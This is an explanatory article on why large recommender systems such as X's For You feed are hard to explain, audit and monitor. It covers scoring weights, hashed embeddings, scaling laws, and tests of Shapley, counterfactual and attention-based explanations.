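# Why complex recommender models are hard to understand and monitor: scale, reinforcement learning and graph-based reasoning

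## How a large recommender decides what to show

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders fill social media feeds, choose the next video or song, and arrange the products on an online shop's front page. The largest choose among millions of items and make a new selection almost every time someone opens the app.

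Users, regulators and often the engineers who build recommender systems have trouble working out why a given post appeared, whether the system behaves acceptably, and whether its behavior has changed. Three developments have made this harder. The models have grown very large. Some companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards over time. Others use a graph, a network of points joined by links (for instance, users linked to the posts they liked), so a recommendation can depend on people and posts several links away.

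### Users, items and embeddings

The *user* is the person the system chooses for. An *item* is anything the system can show: a post, a film, a pair of shoes. An *interaction* is a recorded event between a user and an item, such as a like, a purchase or an eight-second pause over a photograph. Since few people tell a recommender what they want, it has to work mostly from interactions.

To compare users with items, the system represents each as an *embedding*, a list of learned numbers. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose the first number measures an affinity with cooking and the second an affinity with football. A user has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), a pasta video has (0.8, 0.1) and a clip of match highlights has (0.1, 0.9). The system scores each item by the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists position by position and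 adding up the results:

- pasta video: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- match highlights: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

The pasta video wins.

In a working system, training sets these numbers, and nobody assigns cooking to the first position. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them over many recorded interactions until users and the items they engaged with have high dot products. The positions in the resulting embeddings may not have readable meanings. For example, rotating all three embeddings above by 45 degrees changes the user to roughly (0.49, 0.78), the pasta video to (0.49, 0.64) and the highlights to (−0.57, 0.71). The dot products are still 0.74 and 0.27, so the recommendations are identical, but each position now blends cooking with football. Nothing in a model that uses only dot products favors the original embeddings over the rotated ones.

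### Retrieval and ranking on X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so it is a convenient example. X (2026) describes the feed's pipeline in the May 2026 README, the file that introduces the code. Most large recommenders share the pipeline's main stages.

The first step is *retrieval*. Running a large model on every post would take far too long, so a method that needs less computation narrows the collection to *candidates* for ranking. According to Google Cloud's guide to two-tower retrieval, retrieval typically reduces millions of items to hundreds, and ranking reduces those to dozens. X draws its candidates from two main sources. One, called Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix Retrieval, searches the rest of the network with a two-tower model. One neural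 network (the user tower) turns the user's features and history into an embedding, and a second (the candidate tower) turns each post into one. The search then returns the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. This is fast because the system can compute the post embeddings before any user requests a feed.

X then adds more data to each candidate, such as its author and video length. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words.

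*Ranking* orders the remaining candidates. X's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. A transformer processes a sequence of elements and lets each one draw on information from others through an operation called attention. In X's model, the sequence holds the user's past engagements followed by the candidates. X blocks attention between candidates, so each post draws on the user's history but its score doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch. The system can therefore store and reuse the score.

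For each candidate post, the model predicts the probability that the user will take each of the fifteen actions listed in the May README, rather than producing a single relevance score. Eleven of the actions are broadly positive: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching the video, expanding the photo, sharing, lingering on the post and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting.

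People choose what goes on the list, and they revise it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the larger code release of August 2026, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds a user will spend on a post. Its author traced the code with the help of AI. In October Elon Musk announced that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

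### The weighted score

Fifteen probabilities do not yet make an order. X multiplies each by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the products:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × probability of the action)

In an example with invented weights, a like counts for 1, a reply for 10 and a report for −100. People tend to argue with post A and quietly enjoy post B.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 20 |
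|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.23 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.28 |

B ranks first when the reply weight is 10, but raising the weight to 20 puts A first, even though the model's predictions about this user haven't changed. For a reply weight of w, A scores 0.02w and B scores 0.18 + 0.005w, so A leads whenever w is above 12. An engineer can therefore change what millions of people see by editing one number in a configuration file, without retraining the model.

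The real weights became public on 13 August 2026. Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026) that a like then had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and sharing by copied link 20. The negative weights were much larger: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. Many readers misunderstood this, divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes, so X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.025 to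 the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.012.

X has also made a change very similar to the one in the invented example. In July, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that the company had begun to favour posts by mutuals, people who follow the user and whom the user follows back. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* locates the mechanism in the August code, where a bonus of 15 raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for mutuals' original posts. A predicted reply probability of 0.02 therefore adds 0.40 to the score of a mutual's original post, compared with 0.10 for anyone else's. The bonus adds almost nothing when the predicted reply probability is close to zero.

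These figures go out of date quickly. According to Mick, an X user who uses AI to go through each release, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72 by early December (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

### Filtering and mixing

Several rules adjust the score after the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the most important ones as they stood in August. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent. That multiplier alone can reorder the two posts in the table. If the user follows A's author but not B's, B's score at the original reply weight of 10 drops from 0.23 to about 0.17, below A's 0.20. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to find out how people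 respond to it. A final step increases variety by penalising posts that resemble each other.

The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35. It selects extra because X then runs another round of filtering to remove deleted posts, spam, gore and the like. In this round, posts by authors the user doesn't follow must pass 26 checks that posts by followed authors skip. Some of these checks rely on spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms. As a result, a post can reach all its author's followers and nobody else.

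*Mixing*, the last stage, combines the ranked posts with everything else that goes into the feed. X identifies which posts advertisers would accept next to their advertisements, and moves posts around so that advertisements appear beside those. It puts suggestions of accounts to follow in the sixth slot. The system also stores scored candidates for three minutes, so a user who refreshes within that time may get a feed built from the same pool without the model running again.

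A post that someone never saw may have failed at any of these points. Retrieval may have missed it, the model may have scored it low, a multiplier may have lowered its score, or a spam label may have removed it after it ranked high enough to be shown.

### Explanation, audit and monitoring

People who want to understand such a feed may be after quite different things.

*Why did this user see post B above post A this morning?* Answering this requires an *explanation*, an account of why the system produced a particular output or kind of output. For the two posts above, with a reply weight of 10, the arithmetic is part of the explanation. B scores 0.10 more than A for likes, 0.15 less for replies, and 0.08 more for its lower chance of a report, so its total is 0.03 higher. "You tend to like posts of this sort" would be true but misleading, because without the report term A would have come first.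 The arithmetic uses probabilities the model has already produced, so it can't explain why the model put the chance of a report at 0.001 for A and 0.0002 for B.

An *audit* checks a system against a stated question or standard, such as whether a feed shows people more angry posts than they would choose for themselves. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study of X's feed examined a similar question and found that the algorithm treats outrage as interest. An auditor needs many users' feeds and a standard to compare them with, but doesn't need to know how the transformer arrived at any single number. The findings apply only to the system as it was during the audit.

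*Monitoring* is the repeated measurement of a running system to notice when its behaviour changes or crosses a limit. It can show, for example, whether the share of posts from strangers has jumped since last week. If X had doubled its reply weight overnight, posts like A would have climbed in many feeds at once, and a daily count of heated threads would have risen suddenly. The count would not have identified the cause or established whether the new feed was acceptable.

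### Three causes of opacity

People who call a recommender a black box may mean any of three things, which Berkeley researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning.

A company may keep the workings *secret* to protect its business or to make the system harder to game. X's May README contained the scoring formula but not the weights. Even with the probabilities for posts A and B, a reader could not have told which post came first, because that depends on whether the reply weight is above or below 12. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity only while the published information is up to date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of the code Twitter released in 2023, notes that platforms change their weights often and that a published table stays useful only if someone maintains it.

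The second cause is the *reader's lack of expertise*. X's code is in Rust and Python, and most people whose feeds it orders can't read either language. People can misread even a plain list of numbers. After the weights became public, a mistaken belief spread that one report cancels 468 likes. The trade site Social Media Today listed several of the weights as points "per action", which could lead readers to the same mistake. Better documentation helps, as do journalists and researchers who can read the code for others.

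The third cause is a *mechanism that nobody can follow*, even with full access and every relevant skill. It lies in the step that produces the probabilities. X replaced its hand-written rules of relevance with a transformer that learns from users' engagement histories, and what it learned is stored only as an enormous quantity of numbers. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that releasing part of the code brings clarity, first of all because the Grok model's role in setting priorities remains unclear. Some of that doubt concerns secrecy, and the fuller release in August answered some of it. The rest would remain even if X disclosed everything. An engineer with the whole model and the user's whole history could recompute post A's reply probability of 0.02 exactly, but still could not explain why it was not 0.005.

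## How size makes a recommender harder to understand

A recommender's size can make it hard to explain a prediction, such as a 2 per cent chance of a reply. Size can mean the number of parameters (the values set during training), the length of the user history the model takes in, the number of models in the pipeline, or the number of users and items. All of these have grown, and each makes the recommender harder to inspect in a different way.

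### Four kinds of growth

Meta (2026) reported in March that its new system for ranking ads, in use on Instagram since late 2025, can run models with about a trillion parameters. Most of a recommender's parameters are usually in *embedding tables*, which store a row of numbers for each user, item or other entity. The rest, called dense parameters, make up the neural network that combines the rows. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking models at ByteDance, the company behind the video app Douyin, with 7 billion dense parameters in live use and 15 billion in offline tests. These counts exclude the tables, so comparing them directly with Meta's trillion would be misleading.

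An embedding table adds less difficulty than its size suggests, because each prediction uses very little of it. A table of ten billion rows with 512 numbers each holds about five trillion parameters, but a model that looks up one row for each of 8,192 past events uses less than a millionth of them. The dense parameters are harder to trace, since in most designs all of them take part in every prediction. Even a version of ByteDance's model that activates only half of its 4.6 billion dense parameters at a time, and predicts equally well, still uses 2.3 billion.

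*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at Meta on histories of up to 8,192 events. A history that long contains about 33.5 million pairs of events, and attention can combine information from any pair. Long histories are also repetitive. During training, the team cut 4,096-event histories to 776 events most of the time, and the prediction error barely rose. This repetition makes it hard to find the reason for a recommendation by deleting one like and checking whether the recommendation changes. If the history holds a hundred other football likes, the prediction may hardly change even though football is the reason for it.

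The number of models has grown fastest at Instagram. According to @Scale, an engineering conference series, the app had on the order of ten models running on graphics processors at the start of 2023, and staff released and monitored them by hand. Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025) puts the total number of machine learning models at over a thousand. An inspector may understand several of them well and still not know which one caused a bad recommendation, because a change to a retrieval model changes the items that every later model can choose from. *Explainability in music recommender systems*, by Afchar, Melchiorre and colleagues, describes the same problem in music streaming. Industrial systems combine separate components for modelling users, songs and the affinity between them, and it is hard to assess how much each component contributed to the final choice.

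More users and items make it harder to check enough of a recommender's predictions, though they don't make any single prediction harder to trace. An earlier version of Instagram's Explore page made 90 million predictions a second, according to Facebook AI's *Powered by AI*. Someone who checked one prediction a minute for a 2,000-hour working year would get through 120,000, or about 0.13 per cent of one second's output. Random sampling can find common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. On a platform with three billion users, a fault that affects one user in a million affects 3,000 people, but a random sample of 1,000 users has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including any of them.

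### What one row of an embedding table stands for

So far each item has had a row of its own. A billion items with 256 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up about a terabyte, which is too much memory for many companies. To save memory, engineers use a *hash function*, a fixed rule that turns an item's ID into a row number. The simplest rule described in *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems*, a 2024 survey, is to divide the ID by the number of rows and keep the remainder. With ten million rows, items 7, 10,000,007 and 20,000,007 all land in row 7. About a hundred of the billion items share each row, and the table shrinks to roughly ten gigabytes.

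The hundred items that share a row also share an embedding, so the model can't tell them apart by ID. A second, independent hash function mostly solves this by giving each item one row from each of two tables. The model adds the two rows or joins them end to end. Two tables of 10 million rows give 100 trillion possible pairs, so only about one item in 100,000 has the same pair as another item.

| Storage for a billion items | Rows stored | Items using one row | Items with the same complete embedding |
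|---|---|---|---|
| A row for each item | 1 billion | 1 | none |
| One hash | 10 million | about 100 | about 100 |
| Two hashes, two tables | 20 million | about 100 | rarely more than 1 |

Double hashing leaves individual rows as crowded as a single hash does. In *Model Size Reduction Using Frequency Based Double Hashing for Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) calculated how often entries would share rows under a method they developed at Twitter, which also gives the most frequent entries their own rows. The chance of two entries sharing both rows became negligible, but sharing one row remained about as common as collisions had been with a single hash.

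Sharing rows between items makes the values in those rows harder to interpret. Suppose the pasta video and the match highlights from the earlier example both use the row (0.5, 0.3) in the first table. In the second table, the pasta video has (0.3, −0.2) and the highlights have (−0.4, 0.6). Adding the rows gives (0.8, 0.1) for pasta and (0.1, 0.9) for football, the same embeddings they had before. The model can still distinguish the two videos, but the row (0.5, 0.3) doesn't represent either cooking or football. Its values are a compromise among all the items that use it, and frequently shown items influence them most because they appear in more training examples. The values also aren't unique, because adding the same numbers to every row of the first table and subtracting them from every row of the second would leave every item's embedding unchanged.

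Finding out what the model has learned about an item therefore requires looking at the complete embedding. This applies to X's code, which uses several hash functions in both retrieval and ranking. Mintlify's *Hash-Based Embeddings*, third-party documentation of the code, gives the default as two each for users, posts and authors.

Good predictions don't show that the rows have clear meanings. The 2019 paper *Compositional Embeddings Using Complementary Partitions for Memory-Efficient Recommendation Systems* combined shared rows in a similar way in experiments on two ranking models. With up to 60 entries per row, the models did as well as or better than they did with plain hashing and four entries per row.

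A row can also come to represent a different user or video. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)*, examined the hashing that most of Meta's models use by default. When they placed 150 million user IDs in a table of 200 million rows, nearly 30 per cent of the IDs landed in a row that already held another ID. In total, about half of the IDs shared a row. A new video that lands in an old video's row starts with an embedding trained for that unrelated video.

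Their remedy is to record which ID owns each row. If a row is taken, the system searches nearby rows for a free one, and when an ID expires, the system resets its row before assigning it to another ID. With 200 million rows and a long enough search, collisions fell to zero. Meta then used a table of four billion rows in a video-ranking model with about three billion monthly users. Each row in use in that table represents one user. For posts, identifying what a row represents also requires a date, because a post's row becomes available again once the post has been absent from the training data for 24 hours.

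### From named features to raw behaviour

A *feature* is a piece of information a model receives as input. For about a decade, large recommenders relied on features that engineers designed by hand, such as a user's past click rate on a topic. If someone clicked 12 of the 40 football posts they saw, the feature is 0.30. An engineer can read that number, change it to zero, run the model again and see how its recommendations of football posts change.

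Zhai and colleagues removed most such features. Their model, HSTU, is a modified transformer that takes in a sequence of events, such as a user seeing a post, liking it, then skipping the next one. Slowly changing facts, such as the accounts a user follows, go into the same sequence. The team dropped counters and click rates, reasoning that a powerful enough model could work them out from the events.

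They tested this with normalized entropy, a measure of prediction error. Meta considers a drop of 0.001 significant. On the main engagement task, the older model scored 0.4982 with its full set of features and 0.5053 with only the features available to the new model. The new model scored 0.4845, and in live tests it raised the main engagement measure by 12.4 per cent. It had evidently learned substitutes for the missing click rates, or something better, but nobody had named them or knew where in the network they were.

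The change also makes the inputs easier to inspect, because they are now events that anyone can recognise. Older models could draw on tens of thousands of features, many with their own code and bugs. But inspectors lose the named quantities that were calculated from events and fed into the older models. A value such as a football click rate of 0.30 gave them a partial explanation of the prediction that they could read directly from the input.

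Companies have moved in this direction at different speeds. ByteDance's 2026 training data for e-commerce still contained more than 500 features. X wrote in its README that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", but the same README lists components that fetch engagement counts and mutual-follow scores for candidates. Even if the transformer never receives those numbers, people still define quantities by hand elsewhere in the system, and these can affect the order of the feed, as with the reply bonus for mutuals.

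### What bigger models gain, and what scaling laws predict

Companies accept the loss of readable features because bigger models predict better. Zhai and colleagues found that older models, which use hand-made features, stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while theirs kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. On their fitted curve, the right item appears among the model's top 100 suggestions about 4.5 percentage points more often for every tenfold increase in computing power. With little computing power, the older models could still perform better.

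Gains are smaller among the largest models. Jiang and colleagues measured the chance that a model scores an item the user acted on above one the user ignored. Compared with an ordinary neural network of 500 million parameters, their design improved this by 0.94 per cent at 500 million parameters, 1.14 per cent at 4.6 billion and 1.20 per cent at 7.6 billion. Making the model fifteen times larger added about a quarter of a percentage point. *UniScale*, a 2026 report on product search at the shopping site Taobao, also reports that adding parameters alone often brings diminishing returns. *OpenOneRec Technical Report*, published in 2025, found that training data should grow faster than the model.

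Researchers disagree about how regular these gains are. In language models, error follows a *power law*, meaning roughly that each doubling of scale removes the same percentage of the avoidable error. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, from February 2026, said nobody had yet established such a law for recommenders. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, from November 2026, gives evidence to the contrary. It reports tests of more than 40 changes to models, data and training methods, in which power laws fitted the resulting curves very closely, with different coefficients for different changes. Landy (2026), in *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling*, also describes a broadly power-law pattern, but adds that the law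 is less straightforward than for language models because ranking models mix so many kinds of components.

Testing a proposed change normally takes a full training run, but these laws let engineers forecast the result from smaller runs. *Predictable Scaling*, an October 2026 paper, cut the computing needed by 79 to 88 per cent this way. However, the forecasts concern average error, and two models with the same average error can produce very different feeds if, for example, one overrates angry posts and the other overrates celebrity gossip. An engineer may therefore know how accurate a model will be before training it, but not which of these feeds it will produce.

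### The argument from size

The case for blaming size runs as follows:

1. A bigger model has more interacting causes behind each output.
2. People can check only a few of those causes.
3. People understand a model only to the extent that they have checked its causes.
4. Therefore, people understand bigger models less.

Long histories and dense networks create more interacting causes, but adding parameters does not always do so. Replacing Meta's crowded tables with a four-billion-row table added parameters but made the model easier to inspect, because users no longer shared rows and fewer causes interacted.

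People can check only a few causes by hand, but software can check many more. Researchers have built tools such as sparse autoencoders to sort a network's internal numbers into units that people might recognise.

The weakest step in this argument is the link between checking and understanding, because how much someone needs to check depends on how regular the mechanism is. X's weighted score grew to about sixty terms without becoming noticeably harder to follow, since every term has the same form. No one has found a comparably simple pattern in the transformer that supplies the probabilities.

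A matrix factorization model can be small and still hard to interpret. It learns an embedding for each user and each item so that their dot products match recorded ratings. With 1,000 users, 500 films and 20 numbers per embedding, it has 30,000 parameters, few enough to fit in a spreadsheet. But none of the 20 positions has a fixed meaning, because the embeddings can be rotated without changing their dot products, as in the cooking and football example. Afchar and colleagues list such models among the black boxes that make music recommendations hard to explain. However, because the score is a plain dot product, an analyst can calculate which items a user could ever get recommended by changing their own ratings.

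A different objection is that replacing many parts with one large model can make a system simpler, as in X's redesign. *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, a blog post, describes the old recommender as many services and hundreds of hand-made features that different teams built up over a decade, and the new one as a single transformer with "a handful of pipes around it". ByteDance's ranking models had also accumulated many small hand-designed components over the years. Jiang and colleagues removed these components after finding that a large enough network captured their benefits by itself.

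Consolidating a recommender's separate services into a transformer makes data easier to trace, so an engineer looking for a lost post has fewer places to search. But it also makes it harder to find out why a post received a low score, because the old services passed named quantities to one another that an engineer could inspect.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that size makes a recommender harder to understand when it adds interactions that have no names and follow no simple pattern. Much of the growth in dense networks and long histories adds such interactions, and so does adding models when nobody has documented how they affect one another.

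### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Many engineers believe that making a recommender easier to understand would make it worse. For *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners and twenty users of Chinese platforms that recommend restaurants and other local services. One practitioner said that replacing deep networks with transparent models would be "trading accuracy for transparency" and would harm users. Others said that competitors could exploit disclosed details, and that a full account of retrieval, ranking and reranking would be too complicated for users to enjoy.

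Afchar and colleagues say that a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "seems a myth", citing earlier work by Zachary Lipton and Cynthia Rudin. They also point out that opacity can limit accuracy, because engineers can use complaints about bad recommendations to improve the system only if they can find out what went wrong.

A direct test would compare the best readable recommender with the best opaque one on the same data, with equal effort spent on both. The industrial scaling studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues compare neural networks only with other neural networks. The older model in the Zhai study had readable inputs but an opaque interior. Named features improved its accuracy, but a model without most of them overtook it given enough computing power. That result was at Meta's scale and doesn't show what a small company with little data would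 gain from giving up readable inputs.

Even a small loss of accuracy from making a model readable would matter to a large platform. *UniFormer*, a 2026 paper on a service that logs over 50 billion interactions a day, treats a 0.05 per cent improvement in ranking accuracy as highly significant. A company with that standard would reject a readable model that was 0.1 per cent less accurate, though few users would notice the difference.

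Some changes make a recommender both easier to trace and more accurate. Meta's record of row ownership made each user's row traceable and improved the ranking model's performance on 14 of its 17 prediction tasks. Performance on the other three stayed about the same, but the model needed more memory.

Most of the users whom Chen and colleagues interviewed cared more about which personal data the platform used than about how the algorithm worked. Many found the short reasons attached to recommendations, such as "delicious", uninformative. One user wanted an explanation mainly when a recommendation was bad, to learn whether the system had made a mistake or the platform had shown the item to make money.

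## Explaining one recommendation and testing the explanation

Many platforms show a reason beside a recommendation, such as "because you watched" followed by a title. TikTok gives reasons for individual videos. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared these reasons with the behaviour of automated accounts that the researchers controlled. One account had never commented, yet 34 per cent of its recommended videos came with the reason "You commented on similar videos".

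That reason was plainly false. Most reasons are harder to check, because the user did watch the title and it is unclear whether watching it affected the recommendation.

### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it names what caused the model's output. It is *plausible* if it sounds right, and *useful* if it helps the user decide what to do. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose a video app recommends a pizza recipe. "Because you like cooking" sounds right even if the model ranked the recipe highly only because it was popular that day. "Ready in 20 minutes" helps a hungry user, though the model may never have received the cooking time. Afchar and colleagues point out that explanations in recommenders often aim to persuade users, which can conflict with transparency.

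A harder case arises when the app shows "because you watched the pasta video", the user deletes the pasta video from their history, and the pizza recipe stays at the top. The explanation may have been false, or other videos may have been enough to keep the recipe there. Suppose the user has watched only two videos, one about pasta and one about bread. An engineer runs the model on every version of this history:

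| History given to the model | Predicted chance of watching the pizza recipe |
|---|---|
| Neither video | 0.10 |
| Pasta only | 0.50 |
| Bread only | 0.40 |
| Both videos | 0.55 |

The pasta and bread videos put the recipe in first place, but either one alone is enough to keep it there. The next-best candidate scores 0.30 whatever the history. Deleting the pasta video leaves the recipe at 0.40, and deleting the bread video leaves it at 0.50, so it stays first in both cases. Deleting both drops it to 0.10, and it loses first place.

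### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. A widely used one is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The calculation starts with an empty history, adds the videos one at a time and measures how much each raises the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each video's increases.

- Pasta first: pasta adds 0.40 and bread then adds 0.05.
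- Bread first: bread adds 0.30 and pasta then adds 0.15.
- Averages: pasta gets (0.40 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.275, and bread gets (0.05 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.175.

The two values add up to 0.45, the difference between the score with both videos and the score with neither. By this measure, "because you watched the pasta video" names the larger of two real causes. However, deleting the pasta video lowers the score by only 0.15, so its value of 0.275 does not predict the effect of deletion.

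An exact calculation soon becomes impossible because each added video doubles the number of possible histories, starting from four for two videos. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested explanation methods on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings in which the average user had about 95 films. With 95 films there are 2^95 possible histories, or about 40,000 trillion trillion, so software has to estimate the values.

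These estimates vary widely in quality. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods by deleting the items each one rated most important and recording how quickly the recommendation left the top five. A Shapley estimate that uses clustering to save computation came last for all three recommenders on both MovieLens and Yahoo music data. Another estimate, based on the model's *gradients*, did much better. Gradients measure how strongly the score responds to a small change in each input.

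### Finding the smallest change that matters

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest set of past actions whose removal would change the top recommendation. For the pizza recipe, that set contains both videos, so the explanation is "If you had watched neither the pasta video nor the bread video, this would not be your first recommendation." The user learns from this what to delete, but not that the pasta video mattered more.

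Checking every possible set would take as long as calculating exact Shapley values, so practical methods take shortcuts. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (2021) describes one called ACCENT:

1. Choose a possible replacement from the original list of top recommendations.
2. Estimate how much each past action adds to the recommended item's lead over that replacement.
3. Remove actions, starting with the largest contribution, until the estimated lead disappears.
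4. Repeat with other replacements and keep the smallest set found.

The method adds up the estimated effects of separate removals, which can give the wrong answer when past actions substitute for each other. Deleting only the pasta video reduces the recipe's lead by 0.15, and deleting only the bread video reduces it by 0.05. These add up to 0.20, less than the full lead of 0.25, so the search would find no explanation. But deleting both videos reduces the lead by 0.45, which puts the recipe behind.

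Nguyen and colleagues measured how often such explanations work. Using a matrix factorization model of the MovieLens ratings, they tried to push a recommended film out of the top three by removing films from the user's history. ACCENT removed about one film on average and succeeded 18 per cent of the time. LXR, which trains a separate network to pick out the important films, succeeded 81 per cent of the time but removed 11 films on average, too many for a short on-screen explanation.

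The comparison was somewhat unfair to ACCENT, which looks for a way to replace the top item, not to push it below third place. ACCENT also estimates the effect of removing an action from the *training data*, whereas the benchmark left the model unchanged and edited only the history it received. Editing the history shows what the current model would recommend to someone who had not watched the film. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines a stricter test: delete the films, retrain the model and check whether the recommendation disappears. This comes closer to showing what the user would see if they had never watched the films, but no platform could retrain a model with a trillion parameters for each explanation. Explainers for graph models have even more possible changes to search, because they may also remove other people's interactions.

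### Do attention weights give reasons?

A transformer gives each past event an attention weight when it combines information from the user's history, and the weights add up to one. If the pasta video has a weight of 0.7 and the bread video 0.3, pasta may be the main reason for the recommendation, though the weights alone don't establish this. Reading the weights takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced them.

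But a weight measures only how much the model uses an event at one step, and the event's effect also depends on the information it supplies. Suppose that, at full weight, information from the pasta video would raise the recipe's score by 0.1 and information from the bread video would raise it by 0.9. Their contributions are then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so bread contributes almost four times as much as pasta. Real transformers repeat this mixing over many layers, which makes the weights even harder to interpret.

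Researchers began arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using language models as their test cases. According to *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights often don't correlate with other measures of importance, and Serrano and Smith found them to be noisy predictors of importance at best. Critics also showed that different sets of weights can lead to almost the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises this criticism along with a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who treat attention as one possible explanation among several and propose testing it on the model in question. Their reply answers the complaint that the weights aren't unique, since even the pizza recipe has more than one correct explanation, but it doesn't justify using the weights without testing them.

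Evidence from recommenders mostly suggests that raw attention weights are poor explanations of recommendations. *Modeling Sequences as Star Graphs to Address Over-smoothing in Self-attentive Sequential Recommendation* (2023) examined the first attention layer of SASRec, a widely used transformer recommender, and found nearly equal weights on three datasets. When every past purchase has about the same weight, none stands out as the reason for a recommendation. *Attention Calibration for Transformer-based Sequential Recommendation* (2023) reports that removing the highest attention weight did not reduce accuracy much and sometimes increased it.

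Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of explanation methods in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*. In one task, a model predicted whether someone would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds. The researchers sorted the events in each person's history by attribution, split them into groups of 5 per cent, hid one group at a time and recorded the predicted probability. They then correlated each group's attribution with the probability predicted without it. A faithful method scores close to −1, because hiding the events it rates highest lowers the probability most.

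On a plain transformer, raw attention scored +0.93, so the events with the most attention tended to matter least. On BERT4Rec, another transformer recommender, it scored −0.75 for the same task and −0.94 for films. Combining attention with gradients gave scores below −0.9 on BERT4Rec and SASRec, but only −0.31 on the plain transformer with histories of 1,000 events, where attention spreads out almost evenly. Integrated gradients, which adds up how the model's score responds to each event as a blank history gradually changes into the real one, scored below −0.9 throughout. So whether attention shows which events mattered depends on the model and the length of the history, and you can't tell from the attention weights alone whether it does.

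### Deletion and insertion tests

Most of these results depend on two kinds of test. A *deletion test* removes the items an explanation names and measures how much of the original score is left. An *insertion test* keeps only those items and measures the same thing. A good explanation should give a low percentage on deletion and a high one on insertion. For "because you watched the pasta video", deletion leaves 0.40 / 0.55, or 73 per cent of the score, and insertion gives 0.50 / 0.55, or 91 per cent, so the explanation passes the insertion test easily but does poorly on deletion.

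Cases like the pasta video are common. Barkan and colleagues took each MovieLens user's top recommendation and removed the two films that their own method, SPINRec, rated most important. The recommendation stayed in the top five for 86 to 98 per cent of users, depending on the recommender. After four removals, it stayed there for 64 to 91 per cent. SPINRec has an advantage over other methods in such tests because it generates several explanations and keeps the one that does best on a faithfulness measure, but removing the films it picked still usually left the recommendation in the top five.

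*Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations* (Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in deletion tests borrowed from image recognition. The tests mix items that supported a recommendation with items that counted against it. They average results over the whole history, although users need a few strong reasons. They also delete a fixed percentage of the history, so at 10% a user with ten films loses one and a user with 500 loses 50.

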